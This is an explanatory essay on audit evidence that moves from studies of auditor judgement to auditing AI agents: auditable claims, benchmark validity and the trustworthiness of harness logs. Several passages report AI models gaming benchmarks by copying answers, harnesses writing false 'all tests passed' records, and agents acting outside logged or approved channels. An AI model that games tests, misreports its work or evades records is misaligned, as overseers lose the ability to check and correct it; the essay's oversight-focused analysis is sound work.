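Early results were fairly encouraging. Michael Bamber's 1983 experiment, reported in *Expert Judgment in the Audit Team*, found that audit managers who rely on reports from more junior auditors took account of how reliable those auditors were. Eric Hirst's *Auditors' Sensitivity to Source Reliability* (1994) found that auditors responded to both the competence and the objectivity of a source, which ISA 500 requires them to evaluate in an expert hired by the company.

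In 1996, Paul Caster and Karen Pincus ran an experiment to test the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's theory of what makes evidence persuasive. Later researchers cite it as one of several experiments identifying what sways auditors, including the amount and consistency of the evidence. Both features can mislead, because one forger can write 20 letters that all agree.

Auditors can respond to a source's objectivity more easily in an experiment than in an audit, because the researcher usually writes the relevant facts into the case. Wirecard's auditors had to work out for themselves that a trustee acting for the company was a poor substitute for the bank as a source of evidence.

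### An AI system's estimate against a human expert's

More recent experiments test how auditors respond when their own firm's expert contradicts the client. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether auditors respond differently when that expert is an AI system instead of a person. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail.

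The participants were 170 audit seniors, who typically run the daily work of an audit under a manager. They reviewed a bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount a bank sets aside for loans it expects borrowers not to repay. All of them received the same evidence from their own firm that the allowance was too low and the bank's profit therefore too high. Half were told that the evidence came from the firm's human valuation specialists, and half that it came from the firm's AI system. Both groups read the same description of the source's accuracy and reliability.

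The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the collateral behind its loans. In one version, loan officers and credit analysts used their judgement and a variety of methods. In the other, the bank applied detailed market data uniformly. The participants then proposed how much the bank should adjust its allowance.

Auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the contradicting evidence came from the AI system than when it came from human specialists, but only when the bank had used the uniform method rather than its staff's judgement. The published paper describes the result slightly more broadly, as smaller adjustments in response to the AI system, particularly when the bank's inputs were relatively objective.

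In a 2015 experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, people preferred their own forecasts of students' performance to an algorithm's even after seeing that the algorithm was more accurate. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Some audit regulators had worried about the opposite problem, that auditors would trust new technology too much.

The bank experiment shows that auditors gave different weight to the same evidence because of a label. It can't show which group of auditors came closer to the correct allowance, because no one knows what that is. The auditors' trust in the uniform method is also worrying, since the bank itself had chosen the market data. A bank that picks favourable data and applies it consistently will get a consistently biased estimate. Similarly, Joe, Vandervelde and Wu found in 2017 that auditors became more comfortable with managers' subjective estimates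 if the supporting information contained more numbers.

Audit seniors took part in the experiment before 2020, when few of them would have used a chatbot, and their attitudes may have changed since. Follow-up work suggests that the effect also depends on the circumstances. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, argue that auditors probably use a mental shortcut, judging evidence by whether its source is human, especially when they are not thinking hard about the evidence. The Gies College of Business (2025) reports a newer study by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford, in which the way a firm described its AI's ability to adapt affected how much people relied on it. If so, an audit firm could change its auditors' conclusions by rewriting the description of its software, without improving the software.

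### Confirming evidence and professional scepticism

Standard setters usually respond to poor judgement by calling for professional scepticism, an attitude that combines a questioning mind with a critical assessment of the evidence. A sceptical auditor doesn't assume that managers are dishonest, but won't accept weak evidence just because they seem honest.

Auditors often see the managers' figure first, which makes it harder to stay sceptical. PCAOB staff warn that auditors may "anchor" on this figure, meaning that they adjust too little from it, and may give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. The staff don't measure how often this happens, but their inspectors did find teams that never revised their original risk assessment after obtaining evidence that contradicted it.

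Laboratory evidence of confirmation bias in auditors is mixed. In 1984 Thomas Kida asked one group of experienced auditors which facts mattered in judging whether a company would fail, and another group which facts mattered in judging whether it would survive. He found only limited support for the idea that each group would favour facts that fitted its question. Auditors tended to pay attention to signs of failure whichever question they had. This makes sense because they may be sued if a company collapses soon after they approve its accounts. They may be less alert when judging a technical assumption inside an estimate.

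Audit firms can also discourage scepticism without meaning to. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016), Joseph Brazel and colleagues had auditors rate a subordinate who had spent extra time investigating a suspicious figure. The auditors gave lower ratings when the subordinate found no misstatement, even though the decision to investigate had been just as reasonable. Most suspicions have an innocent explanation, so a junior auditor who is treated this way will soon learn to be less sceptical.

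The IAASB lists stronger application of professional scepticism among the main changes in its August 2026 drafts. The aim is reasonable, but requiring scepticism doesn't change how managers rate staff who go over budget, and inspectors can judge an auditor's scepticism only from the work in the file.

### Principles or detailed rules

This difficulty is part of an older dispute about how specific auditing standards should be. Critics of principles-based standards argue that words such as "consider" and "evaluate" allow auditors to accept weak evidence. An auditor who accepted a PDF bank statement from the finance director can say that it seemed reliable enough in the circumstances. The inspector then has to show that the judgement was unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that the auditor skipped a required step. The CLS Blue Sky Blog quotes a large law firm's advice from July 2026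 that there has "never been a better time" to contest such findings.

The IAASB replies that rules tied to particular technologies go out of date. In 2026 it concluded that principles, along with guidance to help auditors judge when a tool is appropriate, are the best way to keep its standards robust and relevant as technology changes. For example, a standard written in 1990 might reasonably have ranked any paper original above any electronic copy. Today that ranking would put an invoice someone printed this morning above a record obtained directly from the bank's system.

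This is a good argument against fixed rankings of evidence, but a much weaker one against minimum procedures. The PCAOB's rule on confirming cash, for example, works equally well for letters, emails and online access, so new technology need not make it obsolete. The same is true of the compulsory substantive tests that the IAASB proposes to drop.

Minimum procedures don't guarantee good evidence, as Parmalat's forged bank confirmation showed. Inspectors still find many auditors who have not properly tested the company's data, although the PCAOB specifically requires it. But the rule makes the failure easy to prove, because inspectors can check whether the test is in the file.

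A rule would be less useful to the auditors in the loan-loss experiment. It could require them to get a second estimate and to record their reasons if they rejected it. But how far they should move towards that estimate would still depend on the quality of the bank's data and the expert's method, which no standard setter can judge in advance.

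## Stating a claim about an AI agent so that evidence can settle it

Auditors judge relevance against an assertion, but most public statements about AI agents don't contain one precise enough to test. Suppose a company says "our agent is safe", and the agent then sends one customer in 10,000 somebody else's address. A critic could call this proof that the agent is unsafe, and the company could call it an excellent record. Nobody can compare P(E | H) with P(E | not H), as the earlier formula for relevance requires, until someone has defined H.

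"Inventory: $4 million" is easier to test than "the agent is safe" because accounting rules define what counts as inventory and how to value it. No agreed rules define "safe", so whoever makes the claim has to supply the rules. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to do this.

### Fixing the claim before the check

The method borrows from the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. Before accepting an engagement, practitioners must establish that several preconditions are met. These include appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria that are available to the report's users, and an expectation that the practitioners can obtain the evidence. If a precondition is missing and the parties can't fix it, the practitioners must decline the work unless the law requires them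 to accept it.

Zhao adapts these preconditions to agents. A claim is auditable when four things are fixed in advance:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule, meaning which findings lead to which verdict

In Zhao's main example, a firm's agent summarises the documents in a folder and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". This claim is much clearer than "our agent is safe", but it still doesn't specify a policy version, period, records or decision rule. The table shows how Zhao rewrites it.

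| Element | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every email with an attachment sent outside the firm must fall within a grant that names its recipient and attachment, and that a signed-in person approved before sending |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's log, written by the agent; the grant log, written by the authorization server; the delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
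| Decision rule | One email shown to break the policy contradicts the claim; support requires evidence that the records cover every email in scope and that each one complied |

The authorization server issues grants, which are recorded permissions. The mail gateway is the server that every outgoing email must pass through. The grant identifies the attachment by its hash, a short code computed from the file. Editing the file changes the hash.

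The order matters because a firm that reads the records first can write a rule that it passes. For example, if the auditor found an email without a grant, the firm might then decide that a click in the chat window counts as approval.

The rewritten claim is also narrower than the original, since it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. The agent could paste a confidential contract into the body of an email without making the claim false. Zhao's definition requires a stated policy but doesn't require that the policy cover what readers care about. ISAE 3000 is stricter, since it requires criteria to be complete and neutral as well as understandable. Zhao suggests publishing the full worksheet beside the claim, which would at least let a careful reader notice the omission.

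Some policies are hard to check however carefully they are worded. A log can show whether an email was addressed to an approved recipient, but someone has to read the email to judge whether it "discloses no identifying information".

### Contradicted, supported or undecidable

The decision rule leads to one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one agent action within the claim's scope broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every agent action within that scope and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

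*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) had already used a similar three-way split for single actions. It shows that one missing field can make a policy uncheckable. If a policy requires approval before each payment but the records have no field for approvals, an auditor cannot tell from them whether the agent followed the policy, however many payments are logged.

A claim about "every" action takes much less evidence to contradict than to support. Suppose the agent sent 2,000 emails in March. One authenticated email that broke the policy contradicts the claim, even if the records for the other 1,999 have disappeared. But 1,999 compliant emails don't support it if nobody can account for the last one. The auditor also needs evidence that the agent sent only 2,000. The agent's own log can't provide that, just as checking the items in a ledger can't reveal a debt missing from it.

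This is stricter than a financial audit, in which one wrong invoice rarely matters. Zhao deliberately leaves out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence. The strictness comes from the word "every". A firm that can tolerate a few exceptions could instead claim that at least 99 percent of emails complied, which an auditor could check with a random sample, as in the earlier test of payments.

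### The external-email case

Zhao considers the March claim under five states of evidence, labelled A to E. In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step. This is enough to settle a question about what the agent could do, but the configuration contains no emails, so the claim about March is undecidable.

State B adds three records of one email, tx-19. The agent's log lists grant g-5531. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that the user Alvarez had approved this grant for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15. The gateway computed the attachment's hash itself, and it matches. This email complied with P-7, but establishing the March claim still requires a matching grant for every other delivery.

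In State C, the agent emails an attachment to press@example.net on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation by Alvarez in the chat interface but doesn't name a grant. The gateway's records show that the email was delivered, and the authorization server has no grant that covers it. If the server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued the grant, this email contradicts the March claim.

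The condition about completeness matters in State D. The agent's record of email tx-31 lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. A storage migration has also destroyed the server's log for that hour. The lost log may have contained a valid grant, so the email is undecidable. The auditor should not report a violation, but should report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

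A lost hour could also affect State C, depending on when it fell. P-7 requires approval before sending, so an hour lost after the email of 6 March makes no difference. If the migration had destroyed an hour of records from before the email, the auditor would have to rule out that someone issued the missing grant during that hour.

State E has a signed agent log in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one. The log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its software doesn't log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The server has no grant for this email, so it broke the policy if the agent sent it and falls outside the claim if a person did. The email is undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

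State C alone settles the March claim. Without it, the claim could not be settled, because nothing would explain the emails in States D and E.

Zhao made up these records for teaching, without running an agent, and has not tested the method. To test it, Zhao suggests planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some fields or logs, and counting how often the method gives the right verdict. Until someone does this, it is unknown whether auditors would judge agents better with the worksheet than without it.

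### Why a logged approval may not cover the action

The chat confirmation in State C is weaker evidence of Alvarez's approval of the email than it looks. The agent's own interface generated it, and the record shows only that something registered a confirmation under Alvarez's account, not what the screen displayed. Alvarez might have seen "Send the summary?" and pressed yes, expecting the summary to go to the firm's outside lawyer.

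Even if the first screen was accurate, the agent might change the recipient or attachment before sending. A genuine signature on a blank cheque has the same weakness, because it does not show that the signer agreed to the amount. An approval is therefore evidence for a particular action only if it is tied to the arguments that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email or the size of a payment.

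Technical standards are beginning to make this distinction. A March draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026) covers agents that ask users for confirmation while working. Under the draft, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and the agent must tie them to a grant from the authorization server. The server might send a notification to the user's phone so that the approval doesn't pass through the agent. The draft also describes transaction tokens, which permit a single transaction and stop working if someone changes its details.

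An IETF working group has since adopted the draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), and replaced it with a newer version. The newer version is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty. According to Zhao, it requires audit logs to include the requested action but not its arguments. A firm could therefore log every required item and still be unable to show whom its agent emailed.

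*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes another way to tie an approval to its arguments. When a tool call needs approval, the system suspends it and stores the complete call, including its parameters. After approval, the system resumes from the stored copy, so the agent can't substitute a different recipient. But the same software runs the tools and handles the approval, so an outside auditor would still want a record of the approval from a system that the agent's team doesn't control.

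Approving the exact arguments doesn't show that the person understood them. Nobody can recognise a contract by its hash, so Alvarez has to trust that the file on the screen is the one identified in the grant. People may also approve requests without reading them if they get 50 a day. Zhao therefore prefers approving a limited batch to confirming every action separately. This seems sensible for similar emails to one recipient, though a document that shouldn't be there is easier to miss in a larger batch.

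### Evaluation scores as evidence

Companies also support claims about agents with scores from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a method for grading the results. A score is evidence about performance on those tasks. Its relevance to a claim about a deployed agent depends on the tasks, the grading and the version of the agent tested.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, give a useful example of how a single score can mislead. One part of their benchmark tests whether a method can spot agents with more capabilities than their task needs, such as a calendar assistant that can delete files. It contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. The measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged capabilities that really are excessive) with recall (the share of excessive capabilities that the method flags):

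F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A combination of five simple rules scores 0.654 across all the sources, not much higher than the 0.601 scored by a method that flags every capability. Flagging everything gives a recall of 1, so that method's score depends only on the share of capabilities the benchmark labels as excessive, which 0.601 implies is about 43 percent. The five rules miss 9 percent of the excessive capabilities, and only about half of what they flag is excessive.

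The scores vary greatly between sources, as Zhao found when rerunning the benchmark.

| Source | Why a capability counts as excessive | Flag everything | Five rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | Two AI models agree that the task doesn't need it | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n | Two AI models agree that the task doesn't need it | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| MCP | Two AI models agree that the task doesn't need it | 0.654 | 0.644 |
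| InjecAgent | Relabelled from a list of user and attacker tools | 0.750 | 0.961 |
| SWE-agent | The agent didn't use it in a recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Synthetic | The researchers added it | 0.763 | 0.842 |
| All sources | | 0.601 | 0.654 |

On two of the six sources, the rules do slightly worse than flagging everything. Their best score, 0.961 on InjecAgent, is also suspect. Every configuration from that source lists the user's tool first and the attacker's tools after it, so a method that keeps the first capability and flags the rest, without reading their names, scores a perfect 1.000.

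The labels are also open to question. In the SWE-agent data, a capability is labelled excessive if the agent didn't use it in one run, though an agent may need a backup tool only when something goes wrong. For three of the sources, AI models produced the labels, and Zhao and colleagues left those models out of the comparison because they would have been scored against their own answers.

A company that builds its agents with n8n would learn more from the n8n figure of 0.411 than from the pooled figure of 0.654. The n8n figure would still be a rough guide, because the two labelling models agreed less often on n8n and CrewAI than on MCP. Zhao recommends that buyers ask for results from each source, a comparison with a trivial method, and the exact version tested.

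### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. Contested definitions were common in alignment benchmarks, which often measure ideas such as "harmlessness". A company that replaces "our agent is safe" with a harmlessness score may therefore still be making a vague claim, because the benchmark's definition of harmlessness may be contested too.

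Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The choice of tasks can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues mention problems from a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger ones.

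Agent benchmarks are harder to grade because an agent can reach a result by many routes. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) separate two conditions. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Outcome validity means the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, they found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in seven.

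In one set of airline tasks from τ-bench, an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38 percent, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35 percent. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it, and the grader counted doing nothing as correct. An agent that never reads the rules is about as likely to pass these tasks as one that understands them, so a pass is almost irrelevant to whether an agent can apply the rules.

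Graders can also fail agents that succeeded. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software, and found that 23 of them, or 15.3 percent, were scored wrongly. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task and the grader rejected the result, and in seven the task was broken. One broken task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

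If an agent passed 40 of 100 tasks and the grader made errors at the same rate, about six of the 60 recorded failures would really be successes. But Dong and colleagues checked only failures, so we can't tell from their audit how many passes were wrong, and just adding six points to the score would be a mistake.

These problems can last for years, as they have with SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Agents try to fix real faults in open-source software and succeed if their fixes pass automated tests. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. METR cautions that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human programmer would, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't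 have produced acceptable code. Still, the claim that a fix passes the tests is narrower than the claim that a maintainer would accept it.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, partly because the old one was contaminated, meaning models may have seen its tasks or solutions in training. The Decoder reports that OpenAI later reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, found roughly 30 percent of its tasks flawed, and withdrew the recommendation.

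By then, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of those tasks were flawed, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the flawed ones. It may have guessed what a vague task required, or found the original solution. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after discovering that some models copied answers from the projects' histories.

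A benchmark can have such shortcuts even if no agent has used them yet. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) finds 24 tasks with exploitable shortcuts in the AutoLab benchmark, although several agents solved such tasks without using the shortcuts. A run without shortcuts is evidence only about that run, because the next agent may behave differently. The paper recommends checking the benchmark again whenever its tasks, grader, harness or scoring rule changes.

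### Whether the tested agent is the deployed one

Even a sound score may come from testing a different system from the one in use. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a common chain of reasoning in which a model does well on a legal benchmark, so a product built on it should do good legal research, and lawyers will catch any remaining mistakes. A good study may support each step, but the chain still fails if one study's conclusion isn't the next one's starting point. If the benchmark supplied the relevant laws and the product has to find them, a high benchmark score is weak evidence that the product will do good research.

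Reynolds suggests checking whether adjacent studies match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period. Auditors similarly refuse to use evidence of existence as evidence of valuation. The check is easy to overlook because both studies may describe their subject as "legal reasoning".

The object of a claim is especially hard to identify when it is an AI agent. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) explains that a company's agent combines a model with tools, company knowledge and policies. Replacing any of these changes the object being evaluated. Suppose a company tests an agent that can only draft refunds and later lets it issue them. The model's name and benchmark score stay the same, but a mistake that used to produce a bad draft can now send money to the wrong customer.

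Zhao would show that the deployed agent is the documented one by comparing identifiers in the run record with the documented versions of the model, the tool definitions and controls such as approval steps. Current guidance covers only part of this documentation. A draft on AI documentation from NIST, the US standards agency, deals with models and datasets but leaves complete systems to future work, so it has no field for an approval step.

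Matching names may still not be enough. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent that interviews job candidates by video. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews in 14 batches, looking for problems such as interruptions, delays and frozen video. The company made three major updates in that time, but the agent's reliability also changed noticeably between updates. One possible reason is that a model supplier can change the model behind a fixed name.

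Two of the reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations when they scored the same batches, more than the agent's estimated improvement of 0.53 over the whole period. When the stricter reviewer joined in May, the raw scores flattened, which hid much of the improvement. Zhang and Esposito could correct for this because the two reviewers' work overlapped. A company that changed all its reviewers at once couldn't tell whether lower scores came from stricter reviewing or from a decline in the agent's work.

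They estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the uncertainty about the agent's reliability is as large as the biggest change they observed from an update. The estimate is imprecise, depends on a few sudden changes, and comes from a single agent, so it shouldn't become a general expiry date for evaluations. Their model is more useful as a guide to planning. When sampling error is small, the best interval between evaluations is

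h = √(2c ÷ κq)

where c is the cost of an evaluation, κ reflects how costly it is to be wrong about the agent's reliability, and q is the rate at which that reliability drifts. If an agent drifts four times as fast, the company should evaluate it twice as often. It should also test again after any material change to the model, tools or controls, even if the next evaluation isn't due for weeks.

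## Records written by the system under review

Even a company that tests its agent every week may need to find out what the agent did on a particular day, and a reviewer usually checks the run record for this. In auditing terms, the record is information produced by the audited party, so the reviewer should test its accuracy and completeness before relying on it, as with the clerk's payment report.

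This is harder for an agent than for a company. If a clerk leaves a purchase out of the ledger, the supplier still has a copy of the invoice and the bank has a record of the payment. As Zhao points out, there is by default no such outside record to check an agent's log against. An email the agent sends does pass through a mail server with its own log, but if the agent opens a confidential file or reruns a failing test until it passes, the harness may be the only thing that records it.

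Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how far an outsider can check such a record. They first searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log that the software itself wrote, in one case with a checksum that the software also computed.

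A language model did this reading and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor gave the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and partial credit on the other. People checked some of the first model's other judgements, but not these verdicts. All sixteen frameworks are open source, so the result doesn't cover closed products such as Claude Code, which may keep better records.

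### How hash chains and signatures work

The easiest protection to add to a log is a hash chain. It uses hashes, the short codes that identified attachments in the external-email case. Anyone can recompute a hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under a good hash function. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

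Here H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of text, and h₀ is a fixed starting value.

Suppose a log has three entries: the agent edits a file, the tests fail, and the agent reports that it has finished. If someone later changes "fail" to "pass" in the second entry, its hash no longer matches h₂. The forger can recompute h₂, but then h₃ is wrong, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who holds the whole log can recompute every hash in a fraction of a second, so the chain reveals tampering by the log's owner only if another party already holds one of the later hashes, called a checkpoint. If a customer received h₃ on Tuesday, nobody can change the first three entries on Wednesday without producing a different h₃. A checkpoint also exposes a log with its last entries cut off, which would otherwise still verify.

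A digital signature shows who vouched for the log. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from h₃, and anyone can check that code with the matching public key. Because h₃ depends on all the earlier entries, one signature covers them all. But if the harness holds the secret key, it can also sign a rewritten log.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues grade this protection from 0 to 3. Level 0 has no protection, Level 1 allows entries to be added but not deleted or reordered, Level 2 adds a hash chain, and Level 3 adds signatures. They also warn that a late signature doesn't show whether the log was changed before it was signed. For example, if a team signs its March log in June, the signature doesn't show whether anyone edited the log in April.

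Even a hash chain that starts with the first entry can only reveal changes made after the harness writes a record. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and then modified aider to write false records. In 14 runs, aider left the model's first reply out of the record. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model had never produced, reporting that every test passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records, as designed, because nobody had changed them after aider wrote them.

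### Why no seal reveals an action that was never entered

Zhao proves that stronger cryptography can't fix omissions. Suppose a policy requires a recorded permission for every email. In one case, the agent sends emails a and b, both with permission. In another, it also sends email c without permission and leaves it out of the log. The log lists only a and b in both cases.

Let R(w) be the records that a reviewer sees in world w, and V the rule that turns records into a verdict. Since R(w₁) = R(w₂), it follows that

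V(R(w₁)) = V(R(w₂))

The two entries are the same in both worlds, but the claim is true only in the first. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict therefore can't return "supported" or "contradicted", so it must return "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the software computes them from those same entries. An outside checkpoint of the agent's log would also be identical in both worlds.

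The proof assumes that:

- the audited party can leave actions out of its records but never records an action it did not take
- independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record what passes through them
- the audited party can't alter or forge those independent records
- an approval recorded by an independent writer for a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

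The first assumption favors the audited party, since aider's invented paragraph shows that a harness can also add things. Dropping it would not weaken the conclusion, because even more possible sequences of events would then fit the same log. The assumption about independent writers is more of a problem in practice, because a gateway that loses an hour of records can't show what the agent sent in that hour.

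The argument doesn't apply if the reviewer has evidence that would differ between the two worlds. For example, if every email has to pass through the gateway, email c appears in the gateway's log. The argument also doesn't apply if the audited party can't omit entries, for example because a component that the team can't alter writes each entry before the action runs.

The argument also concerns certainty, while auditors offer only reasonable assurance. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the agent broke the policy. If the harness fails to record a violation one time in ten, a clean log lowers that chance to about 1.1 percent (0.01 ÷ 0.91). If the harness always hides violations, a clean log leaves it at 10 percent. An ordinary log may therefore be fair evidence that no accidental violation occurred, but it is useless when the harness or team conceals violations.

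### Integrity, completeness and scope

A log can fail in several ways that a reviewer needs to test separately.

| Property | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Has anyone changed the entries since the harness wrote them? | An engineer changes "failed" to "passed" the next day |
| Occurrence | Did each recorded event happen? | The harness records a test run that never took place |
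| Completeness | Does every action have an entry? | The harness never logs one of the model's replies |
| Scope | What does the record cover, and did the observation finish? | A file contains only the first part of a web page |

A hash chain protects only one of these, integrity. Verifying the chain does not prove that the records are complete, just as checking every item in a ledger does not prove that no debts are missing from it.

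An entry can also exist but lack necessary details. Nian and colleagues measure missing entries and missing details separately. Their action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity is the share of necessary fields that the record preserves. A log that records that each database query happened, but not what the agent asked for, has full coverage and very low fidelity.

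In the formal version of their missing-field result, a policy is undecidable if any field it needs is absent from every relevant entry. This is slightly too strong for policies with several conditions. Suppose a policy requires every email to have a listed recipient and a manager's approval. A log that records recipients but not approvals can't show that an email complied, but it can show that an email broke the policy by going to an unlisted recipient.

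*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by who could still have tampered with it unnoticed.

| Grade | Kind of record | Tampering that becomes detectable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | None |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | Changes by the agent |
| 2 | Signed records, with checkpoints held by an outside witness | Later changes by the operator, host or provider |
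| 3 | Records produced in attested execution | Records the provider invents before committing them to the log |

In attested execution, a protected part of the processor issues signed proof of which program ran. An attacker who compromises that hardware can defeat evidence of every grade. The evidence as a whole gets the grade of the weakest record that the conclusion depends on.

A harness that signs its own log reaches Level 3 on the scale in *Auditable Agents*, but without an outside witness it reaches only grade 1 on the scale used here. The second scale is more useful because it shows whom the auditor must still trust. It also exposes a gap in the EU AI Act. The Act will require high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for one group of uses, but Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident.

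Even grade 3 does not indicate how much a record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that collected pages from 3,413 public addresses. It excluded 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. Of these, 74 had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the collecting tool's limit. A hash of a truncated page can be correct, signed and witnessed, but it is evidence only about the part the tool collected.

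They therefore ask for a declared scope beside each important record, giving the population the record came from, what the collector excluded and why, and whether the observation finished. Without this declaration, a record can support conclusions only about what was observed. The rule is sensible, but a scope declaration is itself an assertion. If the harness drops some replies without its developers knowing, they will declare the log complete in good faith.

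### Omissions that nobody planned

Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding agents, omits some model replies from its saved records. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, the harness refuses the reply and asks for a single call. The saved record contains neither the reply nor the refusal, so the run looks orderly and complete to a reader.

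In 28 runs of an unmodified release of SWE-agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9 percent) were missing from the saved records. The missing calls came from 19 of the runs. SWE-agent had dropped 21 of them because they arrived together and 14 because they contained an argument it did not accept. The other two omissions were unexplained.

SWE-agent refused those 35 calls, so their absence from the record doesn't hide any changes to files. But the omission matters to a reviewer looking for dangerous behaviour, because if a model tried to delete a database in a refused reply, the saved record would not show the attempt.

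The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and 31 of the 33 came from SWE-agent. A reader could not tell from a record whether it was one of the misleading ones.

### What people and AI models can tell from a record

Dai and colleagues had five harnesses attempt fourteen programming tasks to measure what a careful reader can learn. Eight tasks were small new projects that reproduced failures from real software, and six came from SWE-bench Verified. The harnesses were aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. Each harness tried every task twice, for up to seven minutes per attempt.

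The agents used Claude Sonnet 5 in the first 140 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in another 140, and then GPT-5.5 in 84 runs on three of the harnesses. Three AI models examined the records one run at a time. For each run, they received the harness's record and two items the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code by the end. They had to reconstruct the agent's steps, name the software fault and judge whether anyone had altered the record, quoting the passages they relied on. A human panel repeated parts of the work.

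The table shows results for the 140 runs driven by Claude. "Corroborated" means that a quoted passage was not written by the agent.

| Examiner | Named the fault | Evidence the examiner called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
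| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

The records clearly helped. With only the final code, the AI examiners named the fault in at most 17 percent of runs. The exact figures depend on the grading, which three AI models did by majority vote. The strictest grader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was also one of the examiners. On its grades alone, Claude would have scored 72 percent instead of 91.

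But the examiners overrated their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted that Claude's gap in them would be at least 10 points, and it was 30. Even the lower figures are generous, because they count tool output that the harness had saved. Only 16 to 22 percent of the quoted passages came from the two items written outside the harness. The same mistake in an audit would be to treat a company's own printout as a letter from its bank.

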